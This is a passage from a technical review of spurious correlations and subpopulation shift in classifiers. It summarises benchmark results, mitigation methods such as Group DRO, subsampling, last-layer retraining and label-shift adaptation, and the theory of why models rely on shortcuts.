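| Spurious correlation | An attribute accompanies one class | The attribute is unrelated to the class | Waterbirds appear mostly on water |
| Attribute imbalance | One attribute value is rare in every class | All values are equally common | Few photographs of any bird at night |
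| Class imbalance | One class is rare | All classes are equally common | Few waterbirds |
| Attribute generalization | An attribute value never occurs | It occurs | No birds in the desert |

Real datasets usually mix these types. Waterbirds, for example, has the first three. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the mutual information between attribute and label, scaled so that 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means that each determines the other. The value for the Waterbirds training data is 0.67. Anyone with attribute labels can calculate this for their own data before choosing a method.

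SubpopBench covers 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, and the researchers trained more than 10,000 models. The main results come from the hardest case, where attribute labels are unavailable for both the training and validation data. Methods that need groups then treat each class as a group. The researchers chose settings by worst-class accuracy, which reduced performance only slightly.

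They also trained the two parts of the network separately, balancing the data either while learning the feature extractor or while fitting the final classifier. The average changes in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM were:

| Type of shift | Balanced feature extractor | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
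| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier closely resembles last-layer retraining. Its large gains on two types of shift support the view that ERM often learns adequate features but weights them badly. It produced no gains on the other two types. Attribute imbalance seems to need better features, though balancing the extractor gained only 1.1 points. When an attribute value is absent from training, neither kind of balancing helps, because there are no examples of that value to reweight.

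Because most of the datasets mix several shifts, the averages do not isolate one type very well. Six of the twelve have only one, according to the paper's own classification. Their worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Only shift | ERM | Last-layer retraining | Best method in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 81.4 | 85.1 |
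| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | Class imbalance | 80.4 | 80.2 | 84.0 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 63.8 | 66.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| ImageNetBG (changed backgrounds) | Attribute generalization | 76.8 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
| Living17 (unfamiliar kinds of animal) | Attribute generalization | 27.7 | 26.3 | 33.1 |

The last column is biased upward because it reports the highest of 17 scores. Even so, the gain on MetaShift is only 3 points, compared with 20 points for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds. Waterbirds also has a rare class, which class balancing corrects directly, so part of the 8.1 points credited to spurious correlations may come from class imbalance. The Waterbirds result probably also benefits from held-out images in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

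Results for absent attributes vary more than the average of −0.4 suggests. On Living17, several methods that balance the classes gained 3 to 5 points, but the best of them still misclassified two thirds of the worst class. On NICO++, another dataset with absent attributes, some methods scored exactly 25.0% or 33.3% in all three runs. These scores suggest that the worst group contains very few test images, so differences there mean little.

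### Groups that miss the cause of the errors

Researchers often choose groups by looking for a gap in accuracy, such as between women and men, and then balance the data across those groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works when something else causes the gap. They took the idea from a real case in which a chest X-ray model was more accurate for one sex, but rebalancing the training data by sex did not help. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires to predict disease, and that these appeared more often in one sex's X-rays than the other's. The gap disappeared once researchers balanced the test data for these objects.

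Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. In their version of CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs, the spurious feature is a pacemaker, and the second attribute is the patient's sex. The pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 95% of the training images for one sex and 80% for the other. A model that used only the pacemaker would have a 15-point accuracy gap between the sexes on data like the training set, but without the correlation it would be right half the time for both.

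On CheXpert, the accuracy of the model trained by ERM fell from 89.8% on validation data with the training correlations to 65.9% on balanced test data. On the validation data, the accuracy gap was 11.6 points between the sexes and 5.8 between patients with and without a pacemaker. On the balanced data, the pacemaker gap was larger, at 22.0 points compared with 5.2 for sex, so someone who chose groups by the largest validation gap would have wrongly chosen sex over pacemaker status.

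The researchers then trained 306 models with different groupings and four mitigation methods, including Group DRO and resampling. For those two methods, the table gives the accuracy on the worse-off side of the second attribute and the gap between the two sides, averaged over the four datasets:

| Groups used in training | Accuracy on the worse-off side | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
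| Second attribute (such as sex) | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Spurious feature and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| All three | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Grouping by the spurious feature and the label narrowed the gap between the sexes more than grouping by sex did. Grouping by sex was about as useful as grouping at random. Across all four methods, grouping by the second attribute alone lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. In the table, however, it scores about one point below ERM, well within the variation between runs, so the evidence that it doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

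The design makes this result almost inevitable for resampling, because each combination of sex and diagnosis already made up a quarter of the training data and there was nothing to rebalance. Group DRO can shift weight from one sex to the other, but even if it put all the weight on the sex with the weaker correlation, the pacemaker would still match the diagnosis 80% of the time. Alloula and colleagues generalized this by calculating, for each grouping, how close the best weighting of the groups could bring the training data to the balanced test data. This closeness predicted performance well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 across datasets and methods. Users rarely know the make-up of the test data, which the calculation requires, but they can run it for several guesses.

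Small mistakes in the grouping matter much less than choosing the wrong attribute. Performance declined when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but Group DRO and resampling still did better than ERM. Splitting correct groups further made no significant difference. A user who is unsure which of several attributes is responsible can therefore include more than one, as long as every combination has enough examples. If there is no reason to suspect any of the available attributes, Alloula and colleagues advise against using these methods. The choice of groups also matters for JTT, because its success depended on which groups the researchers used to select the model.

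### Several shortcuts at once

Even a correct grouping may cover only one of several spurious features (also called shortcuts). Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it, and the task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan or hatchback, or country, such as a truck or van. In the training set, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear at the same rates with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows or horses. The two correlations are independent, so both features match the car in 90.25% of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither does in 0.25%.

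The table shows accuracy on the training mix of groups, followed by the change in percentage points when one or both features do not match the car.

| Method | Shortcut labels in training | Training mix | Background contradicts | Object contradicts | Both contradict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
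| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

With labels for the background only, Group DRO nearly removed the model's reliance on the background but more than doubled the loss from a contradicting object. A likely reason is that balancing the backgrounds leaves the object as the only easy clue, and it is still right 95% of the time. With labels for the object only, the reverse happened. The "Whac-A-Mole" in the title refers to this pattern, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

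Worst-group accuracy alone would not have revealed this. The loss when both features contradict the car shrank in all four rows with labels for one shortcut, so a user who watched only that group would have seen an improvement. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the expected shift. If cars may appear on unusual backgrounds but will keep their usual objects, training with object labels makes performance considerably worse.

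Labelling both features fixes the problem, but subsampling with those labels lost 26 points on the training mix, because cutting all eight groups to the size of the smallest keeps only 1% of the images. In general, with two equally common classes and m independent shortcuts that each match the class 95% of the time, subsampling keeps 0.1^m of the data, so a third shortcut would leave only 0.1% of the images.

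Inferring the groups did not avoid this problem. JTT builds its error set from an early model, and on UrbanCars the early model changed quickly. After one epoch, its predictions agreed with the background 82.6% of the time and with the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. With a one-epoch first model, JTT reduced the loss due to an unusual background from 15.3 to 8.1 points but raised the loss due to an unusual object from 11.2 to 13.3. With a two-epoch first model, the background loss rose to 23.3 points and the object loss fell to 5.3. A user who doesn't know about both shortcuts cannot tell which one JTT will mitigate at a given stopping point.

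Li, Evtimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in ImageNet, and also a new shortcut. Many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently from the websites of carton factories, but none of the carton pictures in the validation set do. Their test set, ImageNet-W, adds a transparent watermark to every validation image. This lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Across a range of models, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. CLIP was tested without any training on ImageNet, and its accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points, probably because its own training data include watermarked carton pictures.

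The evidence that mitigation strengthens other shortcuts is weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on images with altered textures reduced reliance on texture but increased the watermark's effect on carton accuracy from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so this increase amounts to three images. Many other increases are only a few percent of the original effect.

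Their remedy is the Last Layer Ensemble. For each known shortcut, the user needs a way to alter it in the training images, such as swapping backgrounds or adding watermarks. A separate final layer learns from each type of altered image and another from the originals, and all of them share a feature extractor. An additional classifier learns to identify the alteration in an image, and its output determines the weight given to each final layer. On UrbanCars, the accuracy losses fell to 2.1 points for an unusual background, 2.7 for an unusual object and 5.9 for both, with 96.7% accuracy on the training mix. On ImageNet, the ensemble reduced reliance on watermark, texture and background together.

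The method needs no shortcut labels for individual images, but the user must know the number and kind of shortcuts and be able to edit each one. The UrbanCars result is close to a best case because the alterations swap exactly the two features that the test changes.

### Shortcuts that people cannot see

Some shortcuts are invisible to people, so a list made by looking at images would miss them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. These traces can correlate with what an image shows. For example, in a large collection of web images, those with captions about football tend to have been taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land.

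To test whether such correlations matter, the researchers recompressed ImageNet's training images with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one combination to each class. They varied the share of images that received their class's own setting and gave the rest random settings. The stronger the correlation, the better they could predict the JPEG settings from a ResNet-50's features, and the more those settings interfered with recognizing the object. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell at high correlations. The features also carried more information about resizing and camera make, which the experiment had not linked to the classes.

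Stojnić and colleagues saw the same spillover when they removed a trace. They added a linear layer to several pretrained models and trained it to make the JPEG settings unpredictable from the features. This also reduced sensitivity to other traces, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same or rose slightly. They point out that this contradicts the Whac-A-Mole result. One plausible explanation is that JPEG compression, resizing and camera hardware all affect the same fine pixel detail, so suppressing one affects them all, whereas an alley and a fire hydrant have little in common. If so, whether mitigation strengthens a second shortcut depends on how closely the two shortcuts are related in the features, though neither study tested this directly.

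### Balanced classes with a remaining correlation

Balancing can also fail because the data are already balanced in the sense the method uses. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds on six kinds of background. Every breed has the same number of images in each part of the training data, but breed and background are still strongly correlated.

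In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of images in one part of the training data and 87% in the other. The remaining images share a common background. At test time, every breed appears on a background that belonged to another breed. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds. The hardest variant looks like this:

| Breeds | Training, part 1 | Training, part 2 | Test |
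|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog and dachshund | Beach | Snow | Desert or mountain |
| Labrador and corgi | Mountain | Desert | Beach or snow |

In the training data, half the dogs on beaches are bulldogs and half are dachshunds, so a beach background rules out Labradors and corgis without identifying the breed. At test time, only Labradors and corgis appear on beaches. Class balancing changes nothing here. Balancing every combination of breed and background would not work either, because some combinations, such as bulldogs in the desert, have no training examples to upweight. In SubpopBench's terms, the test combines a spurious correlation with attribute generalization, the type of shift on which no method made reliable progress.

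All the methods scored 98% to 99% on new images that had the same correlations as the training data. With a ResNet-50 on the hardest many-to-many variant, ERM fell to 58.7% and Group DRO to 60.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Group DRO treated the two parts of the training data as its groups, and in both parts the same pairs of breeds had backgrounds that no other breed had. CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of the features similar across the two parts, reached 68.0%, and the related method CausIRL reached 68.9%. These two may do better because they use the change in backgrounds between the parts, although Lynch and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also chose the difficulty levels by how badly ERM did, so the size of the gap to ERM needs some caution.

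### Model size and training data

A user might hope that a larger pretrained model would make these choices unnecessary. In July 2026, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 publicly available models of the CLIP type, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They used the models without further training and calculated rank correlations, which measure how consistently models that are higher on one scale are also higher on another. The measure was overall accuracy for ImageNet and worst-group accuracy for the other two datasets:

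| | ImageNet | CelebA (one spurious attribute) | UrbanCars (two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were clearly better on ImageNet, but on UrbanCars model size was almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy. ImageNet accuracy also predicted worst-group accuracy poorly. Three models that scored between 83.0% and 85.0% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

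The 0.05 correlation is imprecise. With a different set of text descriptions for the classes, it was 0.19. A 95% confidence interval around 0.05 would run from about −0.09 to 0.19 even if the 194 models were independent, and they aren't, because many share a design or a training set. The general pattern of decline held with both sets of descriptions.

CelebA contains photographs of faces and UrbanCars contains pasted scenes, so the drop from 0.48 to 0.05 could have causes other than the number of spurious attributes. A comparison within UrbanCars addresses this. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when background and object both matched the car, 0.49 when only the background contradicted it, 0.25 when only the object did, and 0.16 when both did. The correlation between the amount of training data and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61. This suggests that larger models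 are better at using context, which helps less when the context is misleading.

Correlations across existing models cannot show the effect of enlarging a model, because bigger models often also have better training data and other advantages. Sarridis and colleagues therefore also compared models that differed only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with 12 gains and 13 losses. In one family, the score fell from 82.4% to 34.4% with the next larger model, and in another it rose from 52.8% to 79.2%. These results show that increasing model size is an unreliable remedy for this problem, but they vary too much to establish that it does harm.

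The case for more training data rests mostly on the correlations, but other evidence also supports it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found consistent gains in worst-group accuracy when they replaced networks pretrained on the standard ImageNet with ones pretrained on larger and more varied datasets. However, more data does not weaken every shortcut. Stojnić and colleagues found that models pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet were more sensitive to camera and compression traces, which correlate more strongly with the labels in that version.

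The evidence for carefully selecting training data is more mixed. Sarridis and colleagues highlight a 25-point difference on UrbanCars between models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, and models trained on an unfiltered one of similar size. The difference is between averages over different architectures, so data selection may not explain all of it. Their table also includes a closer comparison, between CommonPool-1B and DataComp-1B, which is filtered from the same kind of web data. Models trained on each averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on CelebA the average was 81.1% for DataComp-1B and 52.7% for CommonPool-1B.

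All these results are for models used without fine-tuning. They do not show how well a mitigation method would work after fine-tuning, where a larger model might still provide better initial features.

### Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

CHORD, published in November 2026, draws candidate groups from several pretrained networks, so the user does not have to name any.

The most relevant test used CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 recordings in which actors express six emotions. Li, Liu and colleagues trained one CHORD model without attribute labels and measured its worst-group accuracy under five definitions of the groups, based on sex, race, two divisions by age, and sex combined with race. CHORD improved on ERM under all five definitions, by 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points, and raised the average worst-group accuracy from 59.6% to 67.0%. The researchers also trained Group DRO models, each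 with the labels for one definition, and these models' averages across the five definitions ranged from 55.2% to 60.6%. However, they did not tune the Group DRO models and trained each only once.

This suggests that CHORD's gains do not depend on one particular choice of groups. The paper acknowledges that the result does not show that the method found five separate shortcuts. The result also does not show that the model used all five attributes as shortcuts in the first place. The paper's seven benchmarks do not include UrbanCars, so it is unclear whether CHORD strengthens one shortcut while suppressing another.

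CHORD's performance depends on the quality of its candidate groups. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with candidates from six pretrained networks and between 82% and 84% with candidates from only the model's own features. When the researchers replaced all six outside candidates with random splits of the same size, accuracy fell to 75.3%. CHORD tests each candidate before using it, which neutralized a single random split but not six.

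CHORD thus assumes that at least some of the outside networks separate the examples along the shortcut, and specialized fields may have few suitable pretrained networks. It also upweights only examples that lie closer to another class in the features of the model being repaired, so it cannot use minority examples that look typical of their own class in those features. On CheXpert, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4%, close to the 74.5% that Group DRO reached with group labels, but average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.6%.

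### Adjusting to the new proportions

The methods so far try to make a classifier ignore the spurious feature. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) argues that this can discard useful information. If a disease is more common in one part of a hospital's population, a doctor facing an unclear X-ray should take that into account, but should not use the proportions from another hospital. The paper's method, test-time label-shift adaptation, estimates the proportions in the new data and adjusts the classifier's predictions to them.

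The model first learns to predict the label y and the spurious attribute z together, so for Waterbirds it would give a probability for each of the four groups. To adapt these to a new place, the method divides by each group's share in the training data (the source, s) and multiplies by its share in the new data (the target, t):

$$p_t(y,z\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p_s(y,z\mid x)}{p_s(y,z)}\;p_t(y,z)$$

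Suppose the model gives a picture a 90% chance of being a landbird on land and a 10% chance of being a waterbird on land. These groups make up 73.0% and 1.2% of the training data. If the two groups are equally common at test time, dividing each probability by the group's share of the training data gives weights of 0.90/0.730 = 1.2 and 0.10/0.012 = 8.3, so the probability that the bird is a waterbird is about 87%. The model's 10% was strong evidence for a waterbird because such pictures were so rare in training.

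Nobody needs to know the new proportions beforehand. The method estimates them from unlabelled images by repeating two steps, starting from the training proportions:

1. Calculate the group probabilities for every new image, using the current estimate of the proportions.
2. Average these probabilities over all the images to get a new estimate.

Sun and colleagues tested this on CheXpert, with sex as the attribute, and on coloured digits. They trained on data with a strong correlation and tested on 21 mixtures, ranging from complete correlation in one direction to complete correlation in the other. ERM became steadily worse as the mixture moved away from the training data. Classifiers that ignored the attribute did about equally well on every mixture. The adapted classifier matched them when there was no correlation and did better when there was one in either direction, because the attribute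 was then informative. With the digits, batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images were enough to achieve this performance, and larger batches came closer to the result with the true proportions.

On standard benchmarks, the benefit depended on how much the group proportions changed between training and test. On Waterbirds, where the test set contains many more minority images than the training set, average test accuracy was 95.2%, compared with 93.2% for ERM. On CelebA and MultiNLI, where the proportions hardly change, average accuracy was about the same as ERM's. On CivilComments, it was 85.0%, compared with 88.0% for ERM, because the largest group is even more common in the test data, which favours a model trained mainly on that group.

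Unlike Group DRO, this method is designed to maximise average accuracy on the new mixture, which it may do by favouring the groups common there. For worst-group accuracy, Sun and colleagues turned the adaptation off and used a version that treats all groups as equally common. It scored 88.4% on Waterbirds, about the same as subsampling. A user therefore has to decide whether the model should do well on average in a known place or acceptably for every group anywhere. In medicine and other sensitive areas, equal-treatment rules may also forbid using an attribute such as sex, even where it improves accuracy.

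The method's central assumption is that images within each group stay the same and only the groups' shares change. A new X-ray machine would violate this assumption by changing the images. The method also needs attribute labels in training and well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 90% of predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. It can only adjust the shares of groups that appear in the training data. If that data has no bulldogs in the desert, the group's training share is zero, and the formula divides by zero.

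## Too few examples that break the correlation

In the extreme case, a group has no training examples. More often, the minority group has very few, and every mitigation method has to work from those same examples.

Waterbirds has only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so subsampling every group to that size leaves 224 images. Reweighting keeps all 4,795 images and samples those 56 more often. In one pass of 4,795 draws, the network trains on each of the 56 about 21 times. After 100 passes, it has trained on each one more than 2,000 times but has had no new examples of waterbirds on land.

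Reweighting wastes less data overall than subsampling. Statisticians measure how much information a weighted sample holds by its effective size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each example. Balancing the Waterbirds groups by reweighting gives an effective size of about 652 images, compared with 224 for subsampling. But all of the difference comes from the larger groups, and both methods use the same 56 images of waterbirds on land. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (2024) proves that the two methods lead to the same model when data is unlimited.

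### Geometric skew

A classifier can rely on a spurious feature because the core feature is noisy or the spurious one is very simple. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked why this happens even when neither explanation applies. They studied linear classifiers on tasks where the core features determine the label perfectly, and found two causes, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

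Geometric skew affects the maximum-margin classifier. Of all the linear classifiers that get every training example right, this is the one whose boundary lies furthest from the nearest example. To find it, one looks for the smallest weights w (ignoring a constant term) that satisfy

$$y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\quad\text{for every training example } i$$

where the label y is +1 or −1. The margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, is then 1/‖w‖. This classifier matters in practice because ordinary gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches it, given enough time, whenever a linear boundary can separate the classes.

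The table gives a small example with one core feature and one spurious feature. Each value is the feature times the label, so a positive value points to the correct class.

| Training examples | Core feature | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, easy | 4 | 2 |
| Majority, hard | 1 | 2 |
| Minority | 4 | −2 |

The core feature always points to the correct class. A classifier that uses it alone needs a weight of 1 to satisfy the condition for the hard majority examples, which gives a margin of 1. The maximum-margin classifier has a weight of 0.4 on the core feature and 0.3 on the spurious one. Its scores are 2.2, 1.0 and 1.0, so it also classifies every training example correctly, and its margin is 2. But a new minority example with a core feature of 1 scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier gets it wrong.

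The minority group in this example has no hard cases, as can easily happen in a small sample. Adding one, with a core feature of 1 and a spurious feature of −2, would change the weights. They would have to satisfy both w_core + 2w_sp ≥ 1 and w_core − 2w_sp ≥ 1, and the smallest weights that do are w_core = 1 and w_sp = 0. Copying the existing minority example a thousand times would not change the weights, because it adds no new condition.

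Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let w_all be the smallest weights on the core features alone that satisfy the condition for the whole training set, and w_min the smallest that satisfy it for the minority examples. If r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ and the spurious feature is ±1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1$$

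The spurious weight has to be near zero when r is close to 1, but when r is close to 0 it is close to 1 or higher, and flipping the feature can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the required weights grew with the number of training images, so a small minority group tends to have a small r. The researchers suspect that the weights grew because larger samples contain harder examples.

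### Statistical skew

Statistical skew can arise even when the minority group is no easier than the majority. Suppose the core and spurious features are both ±1, and the spurious feature matches the label in a share p of the examples. The maximum-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature for any p below 1, but gradient descent takes a very long time to converge to it. The first step raises the spurious weight p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times as much as the core weight, which is 0.9 times as much when p is 0.95. Later steps have to undo the increase in the spurious weight, but they become smaller as the model fits the examples better.

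For continuous gradient descent on the exponential loss, starting from zero, the equations have an exact solution:

$$w_{\text{sp}}(t)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t},\qquad w_{\text{core}}(t)=\tfrac12\ln\big[(1+2pt)(1+2(1-p)t)\big]$$

With p = 0.95, the spurious weight falls from 37% of the core weight at time 100 to 18% at time 10,000, and is still 11% at time one million.

To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a spurious feature that contradicted it. They repeated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. Repetition adds no new conditions, so there was no geometric skew, but networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the spurious feature.

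Reweighting fixes statistical skew. If both groups have equal weight, p is effectively 0.5 and the spurious weight stays at zero throughout training. Reweighting does not fix geometric skew, because that requires adding new minority examples or removing majority ones.

### Memorization in large networks

A large enough network can also fit the minority examples without learning anything that applies to new ones. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size with reweighted groups. For CelebA, they widened a ResNet-10. For Waterbirds, they fitted logistic regression to an increasing number of random combinations of features from a fixed network.

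| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, networks that fit all training data | 0% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all training data | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with size, so a user who watched only that would have chosen the larger models.

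The researchers explain the pattern by counting how many examples a model has to memorize. In their theoretical model, the core feature is noisy, unlike in Nagarajan and colleagues' tasks, and each example also carries many random noise features. A large model can memorize an example by putting weight on that example's particular noise, with almost no effect on other predictions. Each memorized example makes the weights larger, and training favours small weights. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize only the minority examples, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorize every example where noise makes that feature misleading. With n examples in total, n_min of them in the minority, and noise of size σ, the squared weights compare as follows, where the γs are constants:

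$$\|w_{\text{use-spurious}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},\qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

In Waterbirds, the background is misleading in the 240 minority images, about 5% of the 4,795 total. Ignoring constants, a model would need less memorization to rely on the background than on the birds if the birds were misleading in more than about 5% of the images.

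This also explains why reweighting stops working. A small model cannot fit every training example, so the group weights determine which errors it makes. A large model can bring the loss on every example close to zero, so reweighting and Group DRO both have almost no loss left to reduce. In the linear case, long training leads to the same maximum-margin classifier with or without the weights. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if majority examples outnumber minority ones by at least 2,000 to 1 and the spurious feature has little noise, a sufficiently large model misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. A small reweighted model can keep that error below one quarter.

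Subsampling helps because it removes majority examples that a model relying on the core feature would have to memorize. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network. The two networks had about the same average error.

The theory describes training that continues until the model fits all the training data. When Idrissi and colleagues carefully tuned their training, including when to stop it, reweighting performed nearly as well as subsampling on Waterbirds. Reweighting can therefore work in a large network if something prevents memorization, such as early stopping or the strong weight penalty that made Group DRO effective.

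The clearest sign of memorization is near-perfect accuracy on the minority group's training examples and poor accuracy on new ones. The ResNet-50 that scored 100% on every Waterbirds training group and 60.0% on the worst test group shows this pattern. Low accuracy on both training and new examples would suggest a different problem, such as too strong a penalty or wrong labels. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found further evidence of memorization inside networks, where interfering with a small share of neurons greatly reduced accuracy on minority examples but hardly affected the majority.

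Checking for memorization means holding out some of the already scarce examples. Holding out a fifth of the 56 images of waterbirds on land leaves 11 for testing, so each image changes the measured accuracy by about 9 percentage points. Cross-validation uses all 56 for testing by training five models and testing each on a different fifth that it did not see in training.

### How far extra majority data can help

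Subsampling seems wasteful, but Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, proved that in some circumstances no method can do much better. Their result depends on several conditions:

- There are two classes and two groups, and the group of each training example is known.
- Half of the test data comes from each group.
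- The input is a single number between 0 and 1.
- The relevant probabilities change gradually with the input, but nothing else is known about them. This is what "nonparametric" means here.

They measure excess risk, which is how much a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one. "Minimax" refers to the best result that any method can guarantee on the hardest data that meets the conditions. If the minority group is a rare class, this guaranteed excess risk satisfies

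$$\text{excess risk}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{600\,n_{\min}^{1/3}}$$

This limit does not depend on the number of majority examples. Even a learner that knew exactly how common each input was in the majority class would still need minority examples to tell whether that input was more common in the minority class. A simple method comes within a constant factor of the limit. It subsamples the majority class, divides the inputs into about n_min^{1/3} intervals, and predicts the more common class in each interval.

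Because of the cube root, halving the guaranteed excess risk takes eight times as many minority examples, or 448 instead of 56. This is only a guide to the worst case, because real images have far more than one dimension and much more structure.

Majority data can help if both groups follow the same labelling rule and their inputs are similar. Let τ be the overlap between the groups' input distributions, from 0 when they share no inputs to 1 when they are identical. (This differs from feature overlap, which compares core and spurious features.) The lower bound becomes

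$$\frac{1}{200\,\big(n_{\min}(2-\tau)+n_{\text{maj}}\,\tau\big)^{1/3}}$$

Majority examples start to matter when the overlap τ is well above n_min/n_maj, which is about 5% for the 240 minority and 4,555 majority images in Waterbirds. The photographs probably overlap very little because their backgrounds differ. In a representation that ignored backgrounds, the overlap would be much larger, and every landbird on land would help the model recognize landbirds on water. This is one way a good pretrained network could do better than the worst case.

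Subsampling falls well behind the best method on some real datasets. In a comparison that Chatterji and colleagues compiled, it was within about 4 points of the best method on most benchmarks, but its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for the best method.

They also tested the theory on neural networks, starting with 2,500 photographs of cats and 500 of dogs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points, while adding only cats gave little or no gain and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original proportions was less than 2 points better than adding dogs alone. The rare group here is a whole class, so the experiment is more direct evidence for the label-shift result than for the case of a spurious background.

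### How much data last-layer retraining needs

Last-layer retraining needs less minority data because it fits only the final classifier. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues used about 500 balanced images to fit weights for 2,048 features. With more features than images, the penalty that drives unhelpful weights to zero is important. Without it, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7%. Retraining more of the network on the same kind of data did not improve accuracy, which was 90.7% for the last block of layers and only 35.6% for every layer from scratch.

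The 500 images came from the validation set, which contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Part of the method's advantage over others may therefore come from the extra minority examples. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced images from the training set instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA.

Reusing training images is a problem because the network has already fitted them, so their features differ from those of new minority images. One fix is to leave the minority groups out of the first stage and use them only to fit the last layer. This raised accuracy on CelebA from 80.7% to 89.0%, while accuracy on Waterbirds stayed about the same at 89.9%. A user with very few minority examples may therefore do better by saving them for the last layer.

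Last-layer retraining works only if the rest of the network has learned good features from other data. Without ImageNet pretraining, it reached only 53.9% on Waterbirds, whose 4,795 images are too few to learn from scratch. It reached 85.0% on CelebA, which is more than 30 times as large. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They found that it could improve performance on the worst group but left models susceptible to spurious correlations.

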